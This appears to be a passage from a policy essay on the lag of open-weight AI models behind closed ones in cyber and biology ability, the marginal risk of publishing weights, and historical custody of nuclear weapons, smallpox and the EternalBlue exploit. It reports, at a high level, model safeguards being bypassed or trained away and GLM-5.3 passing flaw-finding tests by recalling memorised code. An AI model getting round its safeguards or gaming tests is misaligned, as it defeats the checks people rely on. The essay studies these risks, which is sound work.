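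AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives separate results for short tasks and for longer attacks on simulated networks. On the 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. One of the longer attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI trusts this result less because it had few such networks and because a model may stall through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

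Barry used Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The other estimates in the table cover general ability.

| Estimate | Open model | What the tests measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
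| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, and arrives at 4.4 months.

The estimates differ partly because open models are weaker at hacking than at most other things. The estimates are also measured from different dates. Raschka puts the gap at 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and at 93 days on 3 December, because the gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. A gap of six to seven months, measured from GLM-5.3's release in August, would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The same gap measured from October, when Barry's estimate appeared,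 would put it level with Mythos Preview.

Raschka also counts only closed models that the public could use, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company used a new model internally for three months before selling it, and an open model matched it three months after sales began, a dishonest chief executive would have had six months to exploit the difference, while customers and thieves would have had three.

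### Scores and dangerous ability

A gap of a few months in test scores may not reflect how useful the models are to a criminal. A weaker model that always helps may be more useful to him than a stronger one that refuses. Closed models refuse many of his requests, whereas AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused a few tasks but complied when the testers asked again.

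Open models are also cheaper. One long simulated attack cost AISI's testers about $85 with a closed Claude model, and would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at its developer's price. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, although repetition won't help with a step the model cannot do at all.

Other evidence suggests that open models are further behind than their scores imply. A forum analysis called *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score more than its ability. AISI's simulated networks also had no defenders, so a model that did well on them might fail against a company whose staff were watching for attacks.

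A gap measured in months also doesn't show how much the best models improved in that time. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cybersecurity when it came out in June, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Two months earlier, Mythos Preview had made one of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump.

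Biology is harder to judge, because the tests may be too easy. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) describes a test of practical laboratory knowledge that OpenAI gave its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. If the test measured the knowledge a terrorist needs, restricting the closed models had barely delayed access to it. Otherwise, the small difference in scores is weak evidence of how much the models differ in danger.

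### Keeping a discovery secret

Anthropic and OpenAI are now trying to restrict a piece of knowledge as well as the models that found it. The weaknesses they announced on 5 December are in the mathematics behind some internet encryption, so a software patch can't remove them and users have to switch to different encryption. The companies recommend post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and were designed to resist quantum computers.

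Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened a system in use, so publishing the attacks did little harm. In December the companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods.

Because of this secrecy, outsiders have to rely on officials' and companies' descriptions of the danger. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that two American government notices of 2 December seemed to disagree. One called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, and the other found no immediate and widespread threat. Both may be accurate, but a bank deciding how quickly to replace its encryption cannot check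 either claim.

The secret may not last, because two companies made such discoveries separately within a few months. Two discoveries are less likely to be luck than one, and they suggest that today's best models have made such weaknesses easier to find and that other developers will find them when their models are good enough. The companies concede that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. The inference would be stronger if they had said when each discovery happened and whether both had found the same weakness. If the weaknesses were different, there may be more to find.

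Suppose the companies start selling models of this ability in January 2027 and open models match them four to seven months later. Many more people could then start searching for the weaknesses sometime between May and August. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing their own encryption by the end of June, and to change critical systems earlier. Organisations that start later or move more slowly might not finish before open models catch up. There could also be less time than this example suggests, because a foreign laboratory may already have a comparable unreleased model.

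A method of breaking encryption is also much easier to steal than a model. It might fit on a few pages, so limits on outgoing data would not slow a thief down. And if the method works on encrypted messages, an attacker who records messages today could read them after learning it, even if the sender has since switched to stronger encryption.

### What a few months are worth

Several organisations working on the problem already expect restriction to delay attackers only briefly. In June, Uren (2026) read a warning from five allied countries' cybersecurity agencies as an admission that they could no longer keep such abilities from attackers (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). In August, more than 100 companies told organisations they had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

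A few months of restriction can be enough time to repair software, but it is uncertain how much they helped in the case of Mythos Preview. Lambert wrote in the autumn that publishing its weights in April would have been "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". By 30 October, after a wave of serious software flaws became known, he was less confident of this.

Stricter American rules alone would not lengthen the delay much, because the best open models are Chinese. Even a ban on American open weights would leave it at about three months. If every Chinese open model disappeared, the delay would grow to about six months, since the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December by Raschka's measure.

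The delay lasts longer for people without expensive hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match frontier models within a year. The longer delay gives some extra protection against an attacker working alone at home, but not against a gang that can rent servers.

A short delay is also a reason for each restriction to end sooner. Once anyone can download a good substitute, refusing to let a water company's engineers use a closed model for the same work mainly hurts the engineers. To keep the restriction, the holder should have to show that its model would still give attackers something the substitute does not, such as better results for people with little skill.

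The company holding the models remains dangerous for longer. Each time others catch up with one model, the company may have a better one that only its own staff can use. It can stay a few months ahead of outsiders for years, even though restriction protects them from each new ability for only a few months.

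## Whether wide release helps defenders or attackers more

When a restriction ends and anyone can download a model, attackers and defenders get it on the same day. Which side gains more depends on what each could already do without the model and how quickly each can use it.

### Counting the harm a release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm if the developer publishes the model, minus the expected harm if it doesn't. Suppose criminals with existing tools would disable 20 hospitals next year. Publishing a new model would let them disable six more, but it would also help hospitals' security staff prevent four attacks. The marginal risk is then two more disabled hospitals that year. A test showing that the model can break into a hospital's network doesn't measure any of these numbers.

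Marginal risk also depends on what other developers do. If two companies have equally dangerous models, whichever publishes second adds almost no risk. Each could defend its release by saying that the other was about to publish anyway, even though together they would have caused all the harm.

Small increases in attacks can add up over many releases. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the number of attacks by no more than 5% over the level possible with existing models. After fifteen releases that each add the full 5%, the number of attacks has more than doubled, although the regulator never approved a large increase. The regulator could instead compare every model with the tools available in one fixed year and limit the total increase. That comparison gets harder over time, because nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been without the earlier releases.

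### Finding and repairing software flaws

Attackers and defenders of software both start by looking for flaws. Defenders then repair the flaws they find, while attackers write exploits for them. Defenders often have the advantage of seeing the source code, and one repair can protect every user.

Zhipu AI reported that its open-weight model GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). A company that downloads such a model can search its own code without showing it to anyone. It also avoids the risk that a host's safeguards will mistake it for an attacker, as happened to Hugging Face in July. The essay *when guardrails go wrong* calls that incident a clear example of open models making defence easier. The holder of a closed model could also prevent such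 mistakes by approving defenders in advance, but only those it knew about before the attack.

Attackers like the same features. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the company Graphistry recommended the earlier GLM-5.2 for security work, and that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass its safeguards. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, points out that open models let attackers look for unknown flaws "in the shadows", since no host can see what they do.

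Finding a flaw protects nobody until the repair reaches users' machines. By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of repairs for only 97 of the flaws (6%), according to *What Anthropic’s Glasswing update says about AI and vulnerability work* (2026). Some of the reports were probably recent, and the projects may have made repairs that Anthropic didn't know about. Still, a model can produce reports much faster than a few maintainers can check them.

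A published patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what was wrong. Anthropic wrote in June that a large share of real-world harm comes from "N-days", flaws that are public but that only some users have patched. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same program, and every 30 days half of the hospitals that are still vulnerable install the patch. An attacker who needs 30 days to write an exploit will find 500 vulnerable hospitals. If a model lets him write it in one day, he will find 977. To get back to 500, the hospitals would have to install patches thirty times as fast, but a hasty update can stop a machine that patients need.

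### When both sides invest more

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In its models of ground invasions and software attacks, extra investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently has probability p of finding each one. The attacker can use a flaw if he finds it and the defender doesn't, so on average he has 100 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws. If the defender repairs only half of the flaws it finds, the attacker has 100 × p × (1 − p/2) on average.

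| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if it repairs half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

Better models help attackers at first. If defenders repair every flaw they find, attackers eventually have almost nothing left to exploit, but if defenders repair only half, better models keep helping attackers. For AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, defenders therefore have to speed up repairs as well as searches.

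Attackers and defenders using the same model may also tend to find the same flaws, which helps whoever searches first. This is a good reason to give defenders a model before publishing it. Defenders still need enough time to repair the flaws, and the time available seems to be shrinking. AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed models in cyber abilities by six to ten months, while GLM-5.2 trailed by only four to seven months.

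### What tests of GLM-5.3 found

In a September 2026 study, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to get around and also measured how well the model builds exploits. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. The difference of six could easily be chance.

Other tests give a more mixed picture of the model's abilities:

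| Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: building exploits | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CyScenarioBench: attacks with several stages | 3 of 13 scenarios | The best result its testers had seen from an open-weight model |

The first two rows come from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, which calls Zhipu by its name outside China, Z.ai. Based on these rows, GLM-5.3 appears to have caught up with the best closed models at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, so the second row doesn't contradict Anthropic's study.

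The third row comes from the security company Irregular. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks. In the scenarios it completed, it moved between machines in a simulated network and repaired its own attack programs when they failed. Irregular also tested whether the model could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Tests of this kind may exaggerate the model's skill, because remembering the original code can expose a planted flaw but not one that was there all along.

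Zhipu apparently didn't plan for GLM-5.3 to be so good at attacks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company rewarded the model for finding flaws, and its score for building exploits also more than doubled. A developer who trains a model for defenders may therefore end up with one that also helps attackers.

Zhipu delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners got access first. The company also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions, according to Baptista and Chen. A developer can enforce that rule on its own servers but not on other people's copies. Two weeks is also very little time to repair flaws, given how few of the Glasswing flaws had known repairs after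 six weeks.

Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, the study's main critic, observed that by 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is some evidence against an immediate disaster, but attackers rarely announce which model they used, and Zhipu has no logs of what people do with downloaded copies. Lambert was less confident by the end of October.

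He had also argued in the spring, in *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, that weights do little for an attacker who lacks computing power and the right tools. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) partly agree. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Zhipu helped write, they say that the danger of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, so at one byte each it needs far more memory than a home computer has. That requirement should stop some amateurs, but a criminal gang can rent servers with enough memory.

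Anthropic's study shows that GLM-5.3 is capable and that its safeguards are weak, but it doesn't measure marginal risk. That would require estimating how many attacks GLM-5.3 made possible and how many it helped prevent. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can benefit from the model too.

### Making a disease and stopping one

Defenders have no equivalent of a software update against an engineered virus. Once an attacker has made one agent that works, defenders have to identify it, develop a vaccine or drug, test it on people, manufacture it and deliver it to billions. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei worried that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials.

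AI may speed up vaccine design, but it does less to speed up clinical trials and deliveries. If biology has the turning point that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, reaching it may therefore require enormous spending on defence. Some of the best preparations, such as cleaner indoor air and stockpiles of masks, would work against a new virus.

The attacker's main obstacle is usually laboratory work, but models do very well on tests that don't involve any. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Jasper Götting and colleagues asked difficult questions about practical virology problems. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes another test, in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average, and those with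 only the internet scored 25%.

Bengio and colleagues write that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

A trial in a real laboratory found much less help from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Shen Zhou Hong, Alex Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone on tasks that together resembled building a virus from genetic material. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the central tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Those numbers are too small to show whether the models made a difference.

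The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success less likely.

Even a "modest" benefit to novices, such as a 1.4-fold increase in success, could pose a serious risk if the harm were large enough. Suppose that over ten years 100 novices try to cause a pandemic and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. Multiplying each person's chance by 1.4 raises this to 13%, and multiplying it by 2.62 raises it to 23%. The starting figures are invented, and the trial measured individual tasks, not whole attacks.

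The trial also ran from June to August 2025, so it can't show how much the models of December 2026 would help. Newer models may be better at diagnosing a failed experiment from a photograph or a description, but they still can't give a novice steady hands, and some participants may have failed for reasons no adviser could fix.

### Safeguards that survive publication

A host's classifiers and account bans don't apply to downloaded weights, so published models usually depend on their training to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have undone that training with little effort, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Tse and colleagues point out that whoever does this can share the altered copy, so later users need no special skill.

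Removing dangerous material from the training data gives longer-lasting protection, because the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, and the protection withstood as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtering did not make the models noticeably worse at unrelated tasks.

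The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone included it in a prompt, so a person with the right scientific papers might get around the filter. The models in the experiment were also small. GLM-5.2 has more than 100 times as many weights, and a larger model may need fewer examples to learn what the developer filtered out.

In modular training, a newer approach, the developer steers dangerous knowledge into a separate group of weights during training and deletes that group before publication. The developer could keep the complete model for approved scientists and publish the rest. Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and colleagues tried a version of this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), using biology articles from Wikipedia as the knowledge to remove. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with a method that suppresses knowledge after training.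 Their method also worked better than filtering when some articles were mislabeled. This is encouraging, but Wikipedia's biology articles are a long way from a frontier model's knowledge of virology. In his July statement, Amodei called more recent modular research by Anthropic and AE Studio promising, but gave no results.

Both methods seem better suited to biology than to hacking. Making a dangerous virus requires specialised knowledge that a developer can try to separate from the rest. Writing exploits builds on ordinary programming, and GLM-5.3 got much better at writing them through practice. Removing everything useful for attacks would probably also make the model worse at repairing software.

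### What a cautious planner could release

A planner deciding which weights to publish could start with models that translate, teach or write ordinary programs but add little to what criminals can already do. The models' users would gain privacy and a service that nobody can cut off. The planner would still need to test each model's more dangerous abilities, since one set of weights can contain both useful and dangerous ones.

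Models that are unusually good at finding software flaws could be released widely later, once defenders have had a head start. The length of that head start should depend on how quickly repairs reach users. Restriction is unlikely to last long enough for a water company to replace an old control system, so the company would do better to disconnect the system from the internet.

The planner has more reason to hold back a model that can carry out a complete attack by itself, at least until people can download an equally good substitute. GLM-5.3 is already a substitute for models of the same ability, but the planner would have to decide again for a much better model.

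The evidence does not support publishing a model that gives expert help with making dangerous viruses. The laboratory trial suggests that such help may be less useful than the written tests imply, but the trial was too small to rule out a large effect, and the damage could be enormous. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because they can't add safeguards on their own servers after releasing an open model. The planner could publish a version without the dangerous knowledge, after well-funded testers had tried to restore it and failed. The tests should also include putting scientific papers in the prompt, which got around the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

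## How nuclear weapons, smallpox, exploits and root keys have been held

A developer that holds back a dangerous model has to keep it secure, possibly for years. Governments and engineers have much longer experience guarding nuclear weapons, the smallpox virus, secret tools for breaking into computers, and the cryptographic key that protects the internet's system of names. Their methods differ greatly, partly because a computer file is much easier to copy than a bomb.

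### Civilian custody of the bomb

Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons* that generals drafted the order to drop two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and the secretary of war approved it. President Truman did not issue the order but let their plans go ahead. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army's chief of staff wrote that nobody was to release a third bomb over Japan without the president's express authority.

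The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took the bombs away from the army and gave them to the Atomic Energy Commission, five civilians chosen by the president. Early bombs had no locks, so anyone who got hold of one could set it off. In 1948 Truman told his defence secretary that he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. Keeping the bombs in civilian storage was the only physical way to prevent that.

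The armed forces objected that they could not prepare to use weapons they did not have. An official history released through the Nautilus Institute (2015) describes a 14-year struggle. In its 1953 *Statement by the Acting Secretary of Defense*, the Department of Defense asked for every completed weapon, arguing that divided responsibility reduced readiness.

The US military gradually took custody of most of the country's nuclear weapons from civilians. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, writes that the United States had about 1,000 bombs when President Eisenhower took office in 1953, and civilians held all but a few dozen. When he left in 1961, it had about 18,000, and the military held 90% of them. Civilians still held some 1,800, more than in 1953, but they no longer controlled whether the country could fight a nuclear war.

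Wellerstein finds no single decision that caused this change. In June 1950 Truman permanently gave the military 90 bomb assemblies, without nuclear cores, for training. In 1951 he sent a few complete weapons to Guam without first consulting the commission. Eisenhower gave the military cores to match its assemblies, then let it keep more weapons overseas. By 1959 he had given it full control of all the weapons there. Each step met a practical need, and none looked like the end of civilian custody.

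The design of the weapons changed too. Some early bombs had a removable core, so civilians could keep the core while the air force kept the rest. Later designs sealed the core inside. Wellerstein points out that designers could have kept the core removable if civilian custody had been the main concern.

### Always and never

Once soldiers had the weapons, their commanders needed other ways to control them. The political scientist Giles David Arceneaux describes the problem as the "always/never dilemma", a term the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) credits to Peter Feaver. The dilemma is that nuclear weapons should always launch when ordered, but never without proper authorisation. A lock that stops a rogue officer may also stop a loyal one who has lost contact with the capital.

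Under the two-person rule, nobody can arm or launch a nuclear weapon alone. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* distinguishes the legal authority to order a launch from the physical ability to carry it out. A president has the authority but depends on a missile crew, which has only the ability. The two-person rule divides that ability among the crew so that one disobedient officer cannot use it.

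Coded locks separate the two more completely, because a crew that has the weapon still needs a code from higher command. *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which reproduces declassified documents on OpEdNews, includes a 1961 account of a Pentagon scientist's proposals for such locks. He thought that an electronic lock was years away but that a mechanical one could already prevent unauthorised use. The armed forces took decades to lock everything. Knight-Boyle writes that some submarine crews could physically launch their missiles without a code until 1997.

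American presidents also delegated some of their authority to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower feared that a surprise attack would cut him off from his commanders, so he told some of them in advance when they could use nuclear weapons without asking him. From 1957 to 1968, standing orders called for an automatic "full nuclear response" if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The response would have struck both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one had attacked. President Johnson changed the orders in October 1968, and later presidents gradually withdrew the rest of the delegated authority, the last of it apparently in 1992.

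The president alone can decide to use any of the nearly 4,000 weapons in the American stockpile, without consulting anyone. Truman wanted this power so that he could prevent a nuclear attack. According to Knight-Boyle, its defenders now argue mainly that it lets the country launch quickly. The two-person rule and the locks protect the country against a disloyal officer but not against a reckless president. A company that requires two engineers to approve every change to a model has the same weakness if both of them take orders from the chief executive.

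### When the Soviet Union broke up

These safeguards depend on the survival of the state in charge of them. In December 1991 the Soviet Union dissolved into fifteen countries, leaving about 35,000 nuclear weapons at thousands of sites. Dick Cheney, then the US defence secretary, estimated that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of 25,000 weapons, they would lose control of 250.

Allison (2012) reports in *What Happened to the Soviet Superpower's Nuclear Arsenal* that no one found a loose Soviet nuclear weapon outside Russia in the two decades after the Soviet Union collapsed. Trucks, trains and aircraft brought about 14,000 tactical warheads, smaller weapons for the battlefield, back to Russia from other Soviet republics. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had also returned all 3,200 of their strategic warheads, larger weapons that could reach American cities.

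The Russians had to keep the risk of losing each of the 14,000 tactical warheads below about 1 in 20,000 to have even a 50% chance of losing none. Allison gives most of the credit to the professionalism of their guards. He helped run American policy at the time, so he had reason to see it as a success. But the good result is hard to explain without the guards, since the government paying them was in chaos.

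The breakup of the Soviet Union shows how much a lock can help when a custodian falls apart. Ukraine was left with enough strategic warheads to be the world's third-largest nuclear power, and its president made the officers guarding them swear loyalty to Ukraine. But Moscow still had the codes needed to launch the missiles. This left time for negotiation, though the codes might not have kept Ukraine from gaining control forever, because engineers there had developed many of the control systems. Allison warned Ukrainian officials that Russia might attack the missiles if Ukraine seemed about to take control of them.

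In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in return for fuel for its power stations and assurances from Russia and the United States about its independence and borders. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued the year before that nuclear weapons were the only reliable way for Ukraine to deter Russian aggression. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Making Russia the only holder of the warheads reduced the risk of theft and accidents, but it left the countries that gave them up more vulnerable to Russia.

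### What Nunn-Lugar bought

The American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress in late 1991 to let the Pentagon spend $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. Their programme, Cooperative Threat Reduction, grew to involve several American agencies. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which ran much of the work, published the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) and a later summary. The table combines figures from both with figures from the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*.

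| Work | Result |
|---|---|
| Deactivating warheads | 7,616, against a target of 9,265 |
| Eliminating missiles | 2,531 by January 2014 |
| Eliminating bombers and missile submarines | 155 bombers and 33 submarines |
| Moving warheads to safer storage or destruction | More than 600 shipments |
| Improving security at warhead stores | 24 sites |
| Finding civilian work for weapons scientists | More than 22,000 people |

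The table includes scientists because they could have sold their knowledge even if every warhead had stayed locked up. In Kazakhstan, Americans also helped pack 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that thieves could have reached, in an operation that NTI (2012) calls Project Sapphire.

The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* put the cost at more than $13 billion across three agencies by about 2011. Allison puts it at $20 billion over twenty years, which is still only $1 billion a year. Eliminating missiles, bombers and submarines in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus accounted for about $2.4 billion of the total.

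Securing nuclear material went less well than retrieving warheads. In 1993 a Russian naval officer stole four kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and an investigator said potatoes were better guarded. More than a decade after the Soviet collapse, securing Russia's weapons and material was only about half finished. The delay was partly political. Russia would not say how many warhead stores needed better security or let Americans visit them, and the two governments did not agree on access until 2003. The main agreement for the programme expired in 2013, and in late 2014 Russia refused any more help securing its uranium and plutonium.

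The Nunn-Lugar programme succeeded partly because Russia was weak enough to accept foreign help but organised enough to use it. Outsiders could not have secured the weapons without Russia's cooperation, and they lost their access once Russia could manage without their help.

### Smallpox in two laboratories

Smallpox killed between a quarter and a third of the people it infected. Vaccination eliminated it country by country, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The following August, Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with the disease. She died on 11 September 1978, the last person known to have died of smallpox. Investigators concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory but never determined how it reached her.

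The World Health Organization (WHO) was already trying to reduce the number of laboratories that kept the virus, and Parker's death made the case much stronger. By the mid-1980s all but two had destroyed their samples or given them up. The two remaining authorised collections were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and in Moscow, and the Moscow collection later moved to Vector, a research centre in Siberia. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* describes the safety inspections at both sites and the committee that has overseen all research with the live virus since 1999.

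But concentration works only if every holder knows what it has. On 1 July 2014, staff clearing out a cold-storage room on a government research campus near Washington found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s. The CDC tested them and found live virus in two. For about thirty years the American government had believed that all its smallpox virus was in Atlanta, and no inspection of the laboratory there could have found these vials.

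Nobody seems to have caught smallpox from the vials, but that was due more to luck than to good custody. A careless cleaner could have broken a vial, and a thief could have taken one without anyone noticing.

### Whether to destroy the last stocks

WHO's member states first discussed destroying the remaining smallpox virus in 1986. In 1996 they set a date, which they have postponed repeatedly since, according to Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again*. *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus* (Tanne, 2005) reports one delay, and MyJoyOnline's *Smallpox decision deferred again* describes another in 2011, when Iran led the opposition to a plan backed by the two countries that hold the virus. PHM, a network of health campaigners that wants the stocks destroyed, still complained about the deferrals in a briefing for the 2024 assembly.

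Supporters of keeping the smallpox virus want to test drugs and vaccines against it. Cathy Laughlin, an American government virologist quoted in Ferber's *Smallpox debate flares again*, argued that the drugs needed after a terrorist attack would be harder to develop without controlled research on the live virus. Some of this preparation has already proved useful, since many countries used smallpox vaccines and drugs during the recent spread of mpox, a related disease.

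Opponents of keeping smallpox stocks worry that the virus could escape or that a government could misuse it. The danger grows because most countries have stopped vaccinating, so fewer people are immune each year.

Destroying the smallpox stocks would no longer guarantee that the virus is gone, because people could now make it from publicly available information with common laboratory methods, according to a 2019 WHO report. This weakens the case for destroying the stocks, since a terrorist group might make its own virus, but also the case for keeping them, since scientists who needed the virus later could make it again. By putting off a final choice, the member states have left the risk of an escape in place, and the two custodians have kept a virus that no other country is allowed to hold.

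### An exploit gets loose

The American National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and helps protect American ones. It found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows, kept it secret, and used it to build an exploit called EternalBlue, which gave NSA hackers access to a great many computers.

NSA staff knew how dangerous their Windows exploit was. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) reports that some officials had discussed whether to tell Microsoft about the flaw long before the exploit was stolen. International Business Times UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked* quotes a former employee who feared that the whole Department of Defense would be vulnerable if a target turned the exploit against the United States.

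The agency told Microsoft only after it learned that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had the tool. Events then moved quickly:

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Microsoft releases a patch |
| April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue and other NSA tools |
| 12 May | Criminals or spies use EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, which scrambles people's files and demands a ransom |

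WannaCry copied itself from one unpatched computer to the next without anyone having to open a file. International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* reports more than 300,000 infected computers, and Fortune (2017) reported victims in at least 150 countries. British hospitals had to cancel appointments. A security researcher slowed the attack the same day by registering a web address that the program checked before it spread. The American government later blamed North Korea.

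One of the world's best-funded secret agencies had lost control of a weapon, and anyone could then download it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to the American military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen. A stolen missile would have been easier to deal with, because the thief could have fired it only once and the military would have noticed it was missing.

The NSA's warning still helped. Without it, Microsoft might have learned about the flaw on the day the exploit became public, before any patch existed. Owners of the infected computers had about two months to install the patch and did not. A warning when the NSA first found the flaw would have given them much longer, but it would also have ended the agency's use of the exploit.

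### How American officials decide what to disclose

The American government weighs these interests through a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. A mostly secret version existed before WannaCry, and the White House published new rules in November 2017.

Under these rules, an agency that finds a new flaw reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends whether to disclose it. The secretariat tells the other agencies, which have five working days to say whether they agree. If they don't, a board from about ten departments and agencies discusses the flaw. Its members consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how useful it would be for spying or police work, and how disclosure would affect companies and allies. They try to agree and vote if they can't, and an agency that loses can appeal to the White House. If the board keeps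 a flaw secret, it has to reconsider at least once a year.

The process includes departments such as Commerce and Treasury, which gives the software's users some representation. But the NSA runs the secretariat and gains most from secrecy, and the rules exempt some flaws that the government learns about under agreements with companies or foreign partners. Techdirt argues that the NSA turned to the process for EternalBlue only once the agency could not stop the exploit's publication, and a rule for sharing dangers doesn't help if the custodian can choose when to start following it.

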